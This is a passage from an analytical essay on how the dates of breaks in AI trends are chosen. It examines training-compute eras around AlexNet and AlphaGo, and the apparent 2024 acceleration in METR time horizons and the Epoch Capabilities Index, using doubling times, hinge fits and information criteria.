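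At least one company was also willing to pay for a very large training run before AlexNet. Earlier in 2012, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections at Google, as described in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012). The training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total, using ordinary processors rather than GPUs.

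Another explanation for the growth in training compute requires no triggering event. Epoch AI's 2024 study suggests that machine-learning experiments around 2010 were small compared with the computing power already available. In this account, developers then found that larger networks worked better and quickly used up the spare capacity, until further growth required large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI proposed this account to explain a slowdown around 2018 and was not confident in it. If it is right, AlexNet was one of several results that encouraged developers to scale up, and the growth might have happened without it.

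Neither OpenAI nor Sevilla and colleagues compared laboratories' budgets before and after AlexNet. Such a comparison could distinguish between these explanations. Without it, the claim that AlexNet increased spending relies heavily on the compute series it is meant to explain.

### What the choice costs a forecaster

The difference between the two studies' doubling times has large consequences when a forecaster extends the trend:

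| Years ahead | Growth at a 3.4-month doubling time | Growth at a 6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12-fold | 4-fold |
| 3 | 1,500-fold | 64-fold |
| 5 | 205,000-fold | 1,024-fold |

After five years the faster projection is 200 times higher. Whether the era starts in 2010 or 2012 makes far less difference to a forecast. Sevilla and colleagues found doubling times of 5.6 months for the 2010 start and 5.7 months for the 2012 start, which give five-year growth of about 1,700-fold and 1,500-fold.

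OpenAI wrote that the trend could last several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon. But growth in the largest training runs nearly stopped at about the time of publication. Alex Lyzhov, in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), found that their compute doubled less than once from 2018 to 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was the largest model of 2020, and Lyzhov calculated that staying on the trend would have taken a training run about 100 times larger, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

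Growth later resumed, but not at the old rate. One way to see how much the 3.4-month figure owed to its end point is to keep AlexNet as the start and measure to later models. The figures below combine OpenAI's estimates for the first two systems with Epoch AI's for the rest:

| Measured from AlexNet to | Training compute (operations) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 3.4 months |
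| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 4.8 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.2 months |

Each doubling time is calculated from only two systems, so it is cruder than a fitted trend. But the estimated doubling time rises by half even though every row has the same start date.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year, or a doubling time of about 4.6 to 6 months. The 5.2-month figure lies within the intervals that Sevilla and colleagues found for the years after either boundary, although they studied all milestone systems rather than only the largest language models.

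## AlphaGo and the large-scale era

The next landmark on charts of training compute is AlphaGo, a series of Go programs. They were built by DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against professionals around New Year 2017. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, followed in October 2017.

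Sevilla and colleagues dated the start of a "Large-Scale Era" to AlphaGo Fan. They described it as a period in which big companies trained a separate class of models with far more compute than the rest of the field. Whether that class existed depends on how they sorted the models and, for two of the four Go programs, on what counts as training.

### How much compute the AlphaGo systems used

| System | Estimate in use from 2018 to 2024 (operations) | Epoch AI's current estimate (operations) |
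|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | – | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaGo Lee | – | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaGo Master | over 10²³ | 3.4 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaGo Zero | about 1.6 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives the higher figure for AlphaGo Zero's training, 1,860 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models to pass 10²³ operations, with over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at about one 250th of the older figure, without giving a reason in its table.

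The lower figures may leave out the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. The program learned in a loop in which its network played millions of these games and DeepMind's software then adjusted the network to predict the moves and the winners. Playing took far more computation than adjusting, because the program ran the network many times before each move. DeepMind reported 3.1 million adjustments, each based on 2,048 board positions. At roughly 10¹¹ operations per position, the adjustments alone took about 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, which matches the current figure. If the lower figures do leave out the games, AlphaGo Zero was one of the largest training runs of its decade only when the games are counted as training.

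### The claim of a separate trend

Sevilla and colleagues worked with the higher estimates. They split the models released from 2016 to early 2022 into two groups and fitted a line to each:

| Group | Models | Start of line (operations) | End of line (operations) | Doubling time, months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular-scale | 60 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²² | 5.9 (4.4–7.9) |
| Large-scale | 19 | 4 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10²³ | 10.7 (7.9–25.6) |

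Their headline doubling time for the large-scale group was 9.9 months, based on a slightly different selection of 16 models. They put the large models 10 to 100 times above the main trend in their abstract, but 100 to 1,000 times above it in their conclusion and online summary. The ranges differ because the gap between the fitted lines narrowed from about 1,300-fold at the start of 2016 to about 30-fold by 2022, as the large models grew more slowly.

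At those rates the two lines would meet in about 2027, and the "large-scale" models would then be ordinary ones, so the pattern could at most have described a temporary gap.

In their online summary, Sevilla and colleagues called the three eras "one of the more speculative contributions" of the paper, and they wrote in the paper that they were not confident in the distinction between large and regular models. The abstract dates the start of the large-scale era to late 2015, an appendix to "between 2015 and 2017", and a 2023 summary of the paper by co-author Lennart Heim to 2016.

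### How a model joined the large-scale group

Sevilla and colleagues gave each model a Z-score. They took the logarithm of its training compute, subtracted the average for models published within two years of it, and divided by the standard deviation of those models. They classed models from about 2016 onward with a score above 0.76 as large-scale.

The authors first looked at the chart and decided which models seemed to belong to a separate group, then chose a threshold that would select them. They also listed 13 models, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, that could reasonably go on either side of the threshold, which is a lot for a group of about 20.

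The doubling time for the large models was 10.3 months with a threshold of 0.76, 10.7 with 0.6 and 11.6 with 0.54, so the growth rate does not depend much on the threshold. This check cannot show that the large models are a different kind of model, because any threshold produces an upper group.

### A break, two populations or selection

If the models after 2016 formed a single population, scattered in a bell curve around one trend, about 22% of them would be more than 0.76 standard deviations above it. Sevilla and colleagues put 19 of 79 models, or 24%, in the large-scale group.

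The selected models would also lie far above the others. The paper's fit for all models since 2016 implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 orders of magnitude around the trend. With that much scatter, sorting a single population would be enough to make the typical model in the top 22% use a few hundred times as much compute as the typical model in the rest. The reported gap of two to three orders of magnitude is about that size, so it is not evidence for two populations. It does not rule them out either, because a real separation between them would itself add to the scatter.

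If the large-scale models were a distinct population, few models should fall between them and the rest. As a rough test, lowering the cut-off from 0.76 to 0.54 moved 12 of 83 models into the large-scale group, whereas a single bell curve would have about six in that range. This counts against two distinct populations, but the numbers are small, and a formal test for two peaks on the original data would be better.

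A break in the whole series should appear as a jump or a change in growth rate in late 2015, either in the average model's training compute or in the record. When Sevilla and colleagues kept all the models together, the line for 2010 to 2016 ended at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and the line for 2016 to 2022 started at about 10¹⁹. That threefold step is small compared with the scatter among models. They also found that the regular models kept growing at the same pace after 2016, with the two lines meeting, and saw this as support for treating the largest models as a separate trend. But they had removed the largest models only from the later period, which lowers the later line.

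Their best evidence for a jump is the series of record-setting models, each of which used more compute than every earlier one. They found a discontinuity around September 2015, with the fitted line rising several hundredfold. This result relied on a short list of seven records between 2009 and 2016. Epoch AI's current table has more models from those years, and the records in it run as follows:

| Date | Record-setting model | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of previous record |
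|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | SPPNet, Microsoft | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 |
| September 2014 | VGG16, Oxford | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 |
| September 2014 | Seq2Seq, Google | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.7 |
| December 2014 | SNM-skip, Google | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 5.4 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan, DeepMind | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 |
| January 2016 | AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 5.0 |
| September 2016 | GNMT, Google | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 3.5 |
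| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101, Facebook | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 1.3 |

AlphaGo Fan raised the compute record by about a quarter. The steepest rise came in the second half of 2014, when the record grew almost 90-fold in six months. Much of that growth comes from SNM-skip, a language model whose compute estimate could be wrong. Without SNM-skip, AlphaGo Fan would have used seven times as much compute as the record from 13 months earlier, a doubling time of 4.7 months. That is close to the usual pace for the largest models since 2010, so AlphaGo Fan does not mark a discontinuity whether or not SNM-skip is included.

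### The effect of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

On the older estimates, two programs from 2017, one of them AlphaGo Zero, strongly affected any trend line drawn through the biggest models. Sevilla and colleagues fitted the record-setting models of 2016 to 2022 with and without them. With them, the doubling time was 8.5 months in the results table, though the text gives one year, and the line explained 66% of the variation. Without them, the doubling time was 7.5 months and the line explained 93%. Removing them raised the number of records from seven to nine, because later models that had fallen short of AlphaGo Zero then counted as records.

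The two programs also made growth within the large-scale group uneven. Its compute doubled every 3.0 months (interval 2.1 to 3.5) from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaZero in December 2017, and every 8.7 months (5.4 to 14.6) after that. The intervals do not overlap, and a single doubling time of about 10 months does not describe either period.

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, looked directly for a slowdown. He kept only models that had used at least 10% as much compute as the record holder at the time, and found that a line with a kink fitted much better than a straight one, by 32 points of BIC. His rule gives outliers a lot of influence. Once AlphaGo Zero had set a record of 1.6 × 10²³ operations, a model needed more than 10²² to enter the sample, which excluded nearly everything released in the next two years.

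### One frontier trend with a slowdown around 2018

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with about three times as many compute estimates and dropped the Z-score. It defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released, partly because a single giant model affects a top ten less than an average or a record. The training compute of these models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7. Using any cutoff from the top five to the top twenty barely changed this rate. The old definition would have given 3.7-fold a year on the same data.

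Epoch AI then searched for a break by choosing the date with the lowest BIC. It fitted both a hinge and a model that also allowed a jump, with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero:

| Model | Master and Zero | Best break date | Interval for the date | Growth per year after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | excluded | January 2018 | October 2016 – August 2019 | 4.2-fold |
| Hinge | included | January 2018 | December 2016 – January 2018 | 3.3-fold |
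| Jump allowed | excluded | August 2018 | September 2014 – June 2020 | 4.8-fold |
| Jump allowed | included | June 2018 | December 2016 – April 2019 | 4.4-fold |

Epoch AI preferred the first row. The hinge beat a straight line by 21 points of BIC and fit better in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data. A stricter penalty for searching for the break date, like the one Boldea and Hall describe, would reduce that margin by roughly another 9 to 14 points with a hundred models, so the data would probably still favor a slowdown.

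The date is much less secure. Epoch AI warned that neither the date nor the growth rates are robust, since they depend on how outliers are treated and whether the fit allows a jump. The range of rates in the table matters for forecasts because, over five years, 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies compute by about 390 and 4.8-fold growth by about 2,500. The narrow interval in the second row is also misleading, because it ends at January 2018, just after two extreme points that largely determine where the hinge can go.

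Epoch AI's text says the hinge model, with 3.3-fold growth, fits best when the AlphaGo programs are included. But in its own results, the model with a jump fits better by about six BIC points and gives recent growth of 4.4-fold. Including the outliers therefore changes the growth rate less than the text suggests, provided the model can fit them on a separate line.

Epoch AI excluded the two programs as atypical of modern machine learning because they play a game, learned by intensive reinforcement learning, and used most of their compute to simulate games for data. That reason does not depend on the trend, but Epoch AI applied it inconsistently. It removed only the two largest cases and kept other game-playing programs that learned by reinforcement learning, such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. In effect, it excluded programs by size, as it had in 2022. The reason has also become weaker since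 2024, because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train their leading language models. The lower current estimates are a better reason to prefer the fits without the two programs, since neither was an outlier on those figures.

The best break date is not near October 2015 in any of the four fits, although the search included that date. The break is also a slowdown, whereas AlphaGo is supposed to have begun a period of exceptional growth in spending. Epoch AI also examined all notable models, not just the frontier, and found that no trend with a break fit the data reliably better than steady growth of 4.1-fold a year.

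### What became of the separate era

The idea also did badly as a forecast. Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and found that fourfold annual growth would have predicted about 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, compared with an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵. A 10-month doubling time from the same starting point gives about 3 × 10²⁴, more than six times too low, and its figure for Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, is almost nine times too low.

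Epoch AI has since stopped treating the large models as a separate trend. Its 2022 summary now opens with a link to the 2024 analysis, and it describes training compute since 2010 with a single growth rate of 4.4-fold a year. Rahman and colleagues used "large-scale" in a different sense, for any model trained with more than 10²³ operations. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee fell short of that fixed threshold, and on current estimates so did every other version of AlphaGo.

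### The compute overhang

Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the 2018 slowdown, which it called a "compute overhang", is that developers used up spare computing power and then needed large dedicated clusters. It put this point at about 10²² operations, beyond which developers also needed better hardware.

The record holders fit this explanation fairly well. GNMT, Google's translation system, reached 6.6 × 10²¹ operations in September 2016, and the record rose by only a third in the next 20 months. The older estimates for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero fit less well, because they put both training runs at more than ten times the compute at which the obstacle supposedly arose, before the slowdown began. DeepMind could have done this with Google's own chips, but in that case the obstacle applied only to companies without such hardware.

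Sevilla and colleagues had suggested other causes for slow growth among the largest models: a global chip shortage, the difficulty of splitting a model across many processors, limited budgets, and companies keeping their largest models secret. The chip shortage began in 2020, so it cannot explain a slowdown in 2018.

The overhang account fits poorly with the explanation for the large-scale era. Both concern the point at which companies had to buy large clusters for a single training run. In the overhang account, having to buy these clusters slowed the growth of compute, whereas the explanation for the large-scale era is that companies' willingness to buy them made compute jump.

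### Evidence on when companies began to pay

Sevilla and colleagues justified the separate trend partly by "a drastic departure in funding" from 2016. If that departure had a clear date in company records, the date could serve as a prespecified break. The available evidence points to several years:

| Evidence | Date |
|---|---|
| Google buys DeepMind | January 2014 |
| Large results typically use 10 to 100 GPUs | 2014–2016 |
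| OpenAI's founders announce $1 billion in pledges | December 2015 |
| Google trains its translation system on 96 GPUs and runs an automated network search on 800 | Autumn 2016 |
| Google introduces a version of its TPU, a chip designed for neural networks, that can train models | May 2017 |
| DeepMind's chief executive puts the hardware used to develop AlphaGo Zero at up to $35 million | October 2017 |

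The founding of OpenAI is the only item close in date to AlphaGo Fan. OpenAI's first training run of comparable size in the current table, for a program that played the video game Dota 2, came in August 2017. Google had put earlier TPUs in its data centres in 2015, but those could only run networks that had already been trained.

AlphaGo Fan's training cluster was similar in size to those of other large systems of its time. Carey quotes DeepMind's report that the reinforcement learning stage of its training used 50 GPUs for a day, which is within the range that OpenAI gave for large results of 2014 to 2016. The program used 176 GPUs in its match against Fan Hui, but that was not training. OpenAI thought that new methods in 2016 and 2017 raised the limit on how many chips developers could use at once. Cluster size is not fully independent of OpenAI's compute estimates, however, because OpenAI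 calculated some of them from the number of chips.

Most published costs have the same problem. Sevilla and colleagues cite $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. The AlphaGo Zero figure is based on public cloud prices for the chips, so it depends on the same chip counts and training times as the compute estimate. Carey thought Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that, or $3 million for the final run and up to $10 million with earlier experiments. Even at face value, the cited costs fall from 2017 to 2020, so they do not show a lasting rise in what companies would pay.

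The $35 million for hardware is a more direct measure of spending, though DeepMind also used the machines for other projects. Seven months later, OpenAI wrote that it believed the hardware for the largest training runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars. Quarterly accounts of each company's spending on training hardware would settle the question, but none of these studies had them.

### AlphaGo as a cause, an early sign or a label

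AlphaGo could have caused a break if its success persuaded other companies to pay for larger training runs. DeepMind kept the October 2015 match secret until 27 January 2016, so nobody outside the company and its owner could have reacted in 2015. Other companies would also have needed time to buy hardware and train a model, so a break caused by AlphaGo's fame should come in late 2016 at the earliest. Google's translation system arrived around then, but Google had a commercial reason to build it, and the record barely moved afterward until 2018. The large runs by Nvidia, Facebook and OpenAI came mostly in 2018 and 2019, during the slowdown.

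The case for AlphaGo as an early sign is stronger. DeepMind had a rich owner and was willing to use a lot of hardware on one project, as other laboratories later did. This makes AlphaGo a product of the change in funding, which must then have begun before October 2015. SNM-skip, at almost the same scale, would have been a sign ten months earlier, but few people outside language modelling have heard of it.

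Sevilla and colleagues mainly used AlphaGo as a familiar name for the first point in a group they had picked out on the chart. Because the date came from inspecting the data, a test for a break at that date would require the critical value for a searched date.

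## Searching for the date of the 2024 acceleration

Two widely used measures of AI capability, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), have risen faster since some point in 2024. Most searches over all possible dates have put this break in the spring. Many analysts credit reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first public one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. If these analysts are right, the searches should put the break at or soon after that date.

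### How the two measures work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and estimated times for the rest. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and they fitted this curve to its results:

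P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The model's time horizon is h, the value of t at which it succeeds half the time. This horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025.

The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which uses a similar curve:

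score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer estimates all three from the full table of results, which in their paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. The calculation does not use release dates. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

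Analysts fit straight lines to the logarithm of the time horizon and to the ECI itself.

### METR's calendar-year cuts

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% interval 166 to 240). For the 2024 models alone, the doubling time was 143 days, and o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). They concluded only that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. They had 12 frontier models, about half of them from 2024 or later.

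In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set to 228 and remeasured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times:

| Models included | Old tasks, days (95% interval) | New tasks, days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
| 2023 onward | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 onward | 109 | 89 |

The first row hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old scores for models from before 2023. The other rows changed because two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new tasks, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. METR describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. The scores have also changed since. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR corrected a calculation error in March 2026 and that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A chart by the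 writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

METR's cuts fall on 1 January, and METR did not present them as break dates. A round date has the advantage of being hard to tune to the data, but it is weak evidence of when the trend changed. Models released from 2024 onward would show a short doubling time whether the trend changed in late 2023, in spring 2024 or, to a lesser degree, in September 2024. More than eight months of these releases came before o1-preview.

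### Two dates from the same time horizons

One analyst fitted a hinge to METR's record-setting models and found that the best-fitting date was February or March 2024. As a check, the analyst removed a random fifth of the models, searched again, and repeated this a few thousand times. The median date was late April 2024, with a 5th percentile at the start of 2023 and a 95th percentile at about 12 May 2024. A second analyst used software to find the date and got March 2024 for the usual horizon, at which models succeed 50% of the time, and April 2024 for the 80% horizon.

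The resampled dates make the estimate look more precise than it is. Any two of the reduced datasets share most of their models, so their results vary less than results from independent samples would. By standard theory, when each dataset omits a fifth of the models, the spread should be roughly doubled to correct for this. A limit of 12 May is therefore too early, although doubling the spread would move it only to about the end of the month.

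Epoch AI searched METR's original scores and dated the acceleration to October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. Most of the gap comes from the release dates in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3.5, so METR tested a close substitute and gave it GPT-3.5's release date, as Kwa and colleagues explain in a footnote. That date is 15 March 2022 in the copy of METR's data on the web page *AI Doubling Rate*. Epoch AI's table uses the substitute's own date, 18 September 2023, which is after GPT-4. The table also gives GPT-4o the date of a November 2024 version, although the model first came out on 13 May 2024.

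With the later dates, both models arrive after better ones and no longer count as records. METR lists 17 record-setting models for this dataset, but Epoch AI's table yields only 15. It also dates GPT-2 to November 2019 instead of February. Refitting the hinge to the same scores shows how much the dates matter:

| Release dates used | Records | Best break date | Doubling time before and after, days |
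|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's table | 15 | October 2024 | 200, 140 |
| GPT-4o moved to May 2024 | 16 | August 2024 | 206, 134 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and GPT-2 all on original dates | 17 | 13 May 2024 | 225, 135 |

GPT-4o has a large effect because its time horizon was 9.2 minutes, barely more than the 8.6 minutes of a GPT-4 version from six months earlier. This makes it a low point just before a steep rise, so the best-fitting breakpoint falls on its release date. Changing only GPT-3.5's date hardly affects the result. The original dates are better because the question is when each level of capability first became available.

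The evidence for a bend in this series is strong. With the original dates, the hinge improves the fit term of the BIC by 15.4, more than the 11.3 required by the corrected BIC, which penalizes a searched date more heavily. The date of the bend is much less certain. A hinge fixed at 12 September fits only 1.8 worse than the one at 13 May. A simple 90% range, which includes every date within 2.7 of the best fit, runs from about December 2023 to mid-October 2024.

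### Epoch AI's search on the ECI

For its main search, Epoch AI recalculated the ECI for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It relaxed its usual data requirements to include models from before 2023, when benchmark results were scarce. It then kept only the 17 models that scored higher than every earlier model.

Epoch AI next fitted a hinge at each of 5,000 candidate dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates in its data. The date with the smallest sum of squared errors was 8 April 2024. The slope rose by a factor of 1.85, from 8.3 points per year before that date to 15.5 after it.

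The hinge also scored better than a straight line, with a lower AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4). Epoch AI counted the break date as a parameter for both scores. It also resampled the data 2,000 times, and the hinge had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

Those margins are weaker evidence than they appear because the break date was chosen by searching. The published AIC values imply a test statistic of about 10.0 at the best date, just above the approximate critical value of 9.11 for a search over the middle 80% of a record. The fit term improved by 9.2, less than the 11.3 that the corrected BIC requires for 17 data points, so the straight line scores better on that criterion.

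Ho and colleagues, most of them also at Epoch AI, had earlier run a similar search on closely related data. They too found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, to be checked against other evidence.

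### Is a five-month gap within the noise?

Epoch AI wrote that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Its best estimate of the date is five months before the release of o1-preview, and its 90% interval runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending 24 days before the release. Ho and colleagues place the break "several months before the rise of reasoning models" in a caption, but in the text they attribute faster progress after September 2024 to those models.

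A defender of the September date could argue that 17 points are too few to date a bend to within a few months, and the data mostly support this. A hinge fixed at 12 September 2024, when o1-preview was released, has a fit term only 2.4 worse than the best hinge. The simple 90% range for the bend in the ECI runs from about November 2023 to late September 2024, which just includes that date, though Epoch AI's bootstrap interval just excludes it. With so few models, neither method is reliable enough for a difference of weeks to rule the September date in or out.

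An error in the data may have made the best date slightly too early. Epoch AI's original table gives Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, a score of 132.3 and dates it to May 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 table gives about that score to a version released on 24 September 2024 and only 127.2 to the May version. Correcting this moves the best date to about 1 May, still more than four months before o1-preview.

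The drawback of this defence is that a range wide enough to include o1-preview also includes Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), GPT-4o (May) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June). An analyst who believed that any of these models had started a new era could also say that the break roughly coincided with its release.

The time horizon gives a similar range, but this is not independent confirmation. The two series share many models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, so a model that was unusually strong or weak for its date can shift both estimates in the same direction.

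### GPT-4's long lead

The slow period before April 2024 is due in large part to GPT-4's long lead. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with an ECI of 125.8. The next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, came out almost a year later and scored only 0.8 points higher. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted just over three months, and that the median lead since February 2024 is about seven weeks.

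A series of records stays flat after an exceptional model, even while other developers catch up. GPT-4 was such a model, scoring about five points above Epoch AI's fitted line, which put it roughly eight months ahead of the old trend. Anthropic's best score rose from 119.2 for Claude 2 in July 2023 to 126.6 for Claude 3 Opus, or nearly 12 points a year, but only the last 0.8 points of that rise show in the record.

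Before GPT-4, the record had been rising quickly. From Gopher, a DeepMind model of December 2021, to GPT-4 it gained 22 points in 15 months, or about 17 points a year. That is slightly faster than the growth after April 2024. The 17 points could therefore show steady growth with a one-year pause in the middle. The table compares that shape with several others fitted to the same points:

| Shape | Growth, points a year | AIC | BIC |
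|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.9 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Smooth quadratic curve | about 6, rising to 16 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Hinge at the best date, 8 April 2024 | 8.3, then 15.5 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Hinge fixed at 12 September 2024 | 9.1, then 16.8 | 44.0 | 46.5 |
| Jump and new slope, fixed at 12 September 2024 | 8.3, then 13.5 | 43.0 | 46.3 |
| Constant slope with a pause after GPT-4 | 15.7 throughout | 36.1 | 39.4 |

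The pause fits best by a wide margin, even though it includes no acceleration. It sets the series back by almost exactly one year of growth. This shape was also chosen after looking at the data, but it would still score best with the heavier penalty for a searched date.

Its weakness is that the fast early growth depends on four models from December 2021 to March 2022. Few benchmark results exist for them, and Gopher's score could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 110. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, and reports that leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions. But without them the series begins with GPT-4, and nearly all of the "old trend" is then the period when GPT-4 led. The record rose by only 1.5 points between March 2023 and April 2024.

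The two September rows show how the choice of model affects the apparent date. The hinge fixed at 12 September has a slightly better BIC than the hinge at the best date, but only because a fixed date does not count as a parameter. The jump model fits better than either hinge. If o1 brought a sudden gain as well as faster growth, a hinge would have to bend early to reach the higher level, which could explain a best date in April even if the change came in September. But when the model allows jumps and the date is free, the best fit puts the break between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus rather than in September.

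### Smooth acceleration

The ECI may also have sped up gradually, with no break at any date. Epoch AI did not compare its hinge with a smooth accelerating curve and left that for later work. On its 17 data points, the quadratic curve in the table scores worse than the best hinge by 1.6 points of BIC, which is too small a difference to rule out a gradual change.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes by how well they predicted later scores. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, but several smooth accelerating curves also did well on both the ECI and the time horizon.

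METR's newer scores leave the same question open. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, fitted a straight line and three kinds of curve to the logarithm of the time horizon, and all four matched the existing data about equally well. Adding the older models produced a visible kink that a single smooth trend fitted poorly. Tomas Korenblit then added a hinged line to that analysis, and its bend fell in early 2024. It received 64% of the weight against a straight line, but Korenblit called this a lean because the two fitted almost equally well.

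### Reinforcement learning before o1

If the trend did bend in the spring, reinforcement learning could still be the cause, because developers may have used it heavily before any of them released a reasoning model. The main candidate is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024 and was unusually good at programming. In METR's original scores, its time horizon was 18.7 minutes, twice that of GPT-4o, released a month earlier. An updated version released in October reached 29.6 minutes, compared with 22.2 for o1-preview. Some analysts infer that Anthropic had trained these models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

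The ECI gives this account less support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 1.7 points above GPT-4o. With Gemini's date corrected, the best scores rose at about 11 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, which is between the old and new rates in Epoch AI's fit. Either an early effect limited to programming or noise in a handful of scores would explain the difference between the two measures.

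The account also makes the date harder to test. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers used more computing power when models answered questions, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Only the last of these changes has a clear public starting date. Companies rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning they used in a given model, so the account could fit a break at almost any time in 2024. If it is correct, the change began before the release of o1-preview made it famous.

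### A shared artefact of benchmark choice

A different objection is that the benchmarks changed. From 2024 onward, researchers introduced many new ones, mostly on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers were training with reinforcement learning. An index that gives more weight to such tests will rise faster even if progress in other skills is steady.

The ECI's method can make this worse. On average, the newer benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as those from before 2024. The α in the ECI formula is meant to correct for sharpness, but the formula assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. If that assumption is wrong, equal gains in ability may produce unequal gains in the index.

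METR's tasks also come from different sources. Those under a minute are single steps of software work, while the longer ones are mostly complete assignments with many successive steps. Small improvements on each step compound over a long task, so models improving at a constant rate could appear to speed up when they move from the short tasks to the long ones. Kwa and colleagues report a jump in success rates where the two sets meet. Without the short tasks, they found growth from 2023 to 2025 about 20% faster than the trend since 2019. If both measures have this kind of fault, their agreement on 2024 is weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

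For the time horizon, the timing counts against the objection. The two sets of tasks meet at about one minute. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of 36 seconds in March 2022, and GPT-4 had a horizon of more than five minutes a year later, so the frontier had crossed the boundary by March 2023. An artefact at that boundary should have produced fast growth from then on, but the horizon grew slowly for another 14 months, until GPT-4o.

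The objection is harder to dismiss for the ECI, because the new benchmarks arrived at about the same time as the acceleration. Epoch AI also tested an index built from WeirdML, a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and found no acceleration. The ECI's acceleration could therefore be an artefact, but progress could also have sped up only on skills that developers had trained for. The WeirdML index also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. A more direct test would recalculate the ECI by scoring each model only on benchmarks that already existed when it came out.

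## Splitting the trend by model type instead of by date

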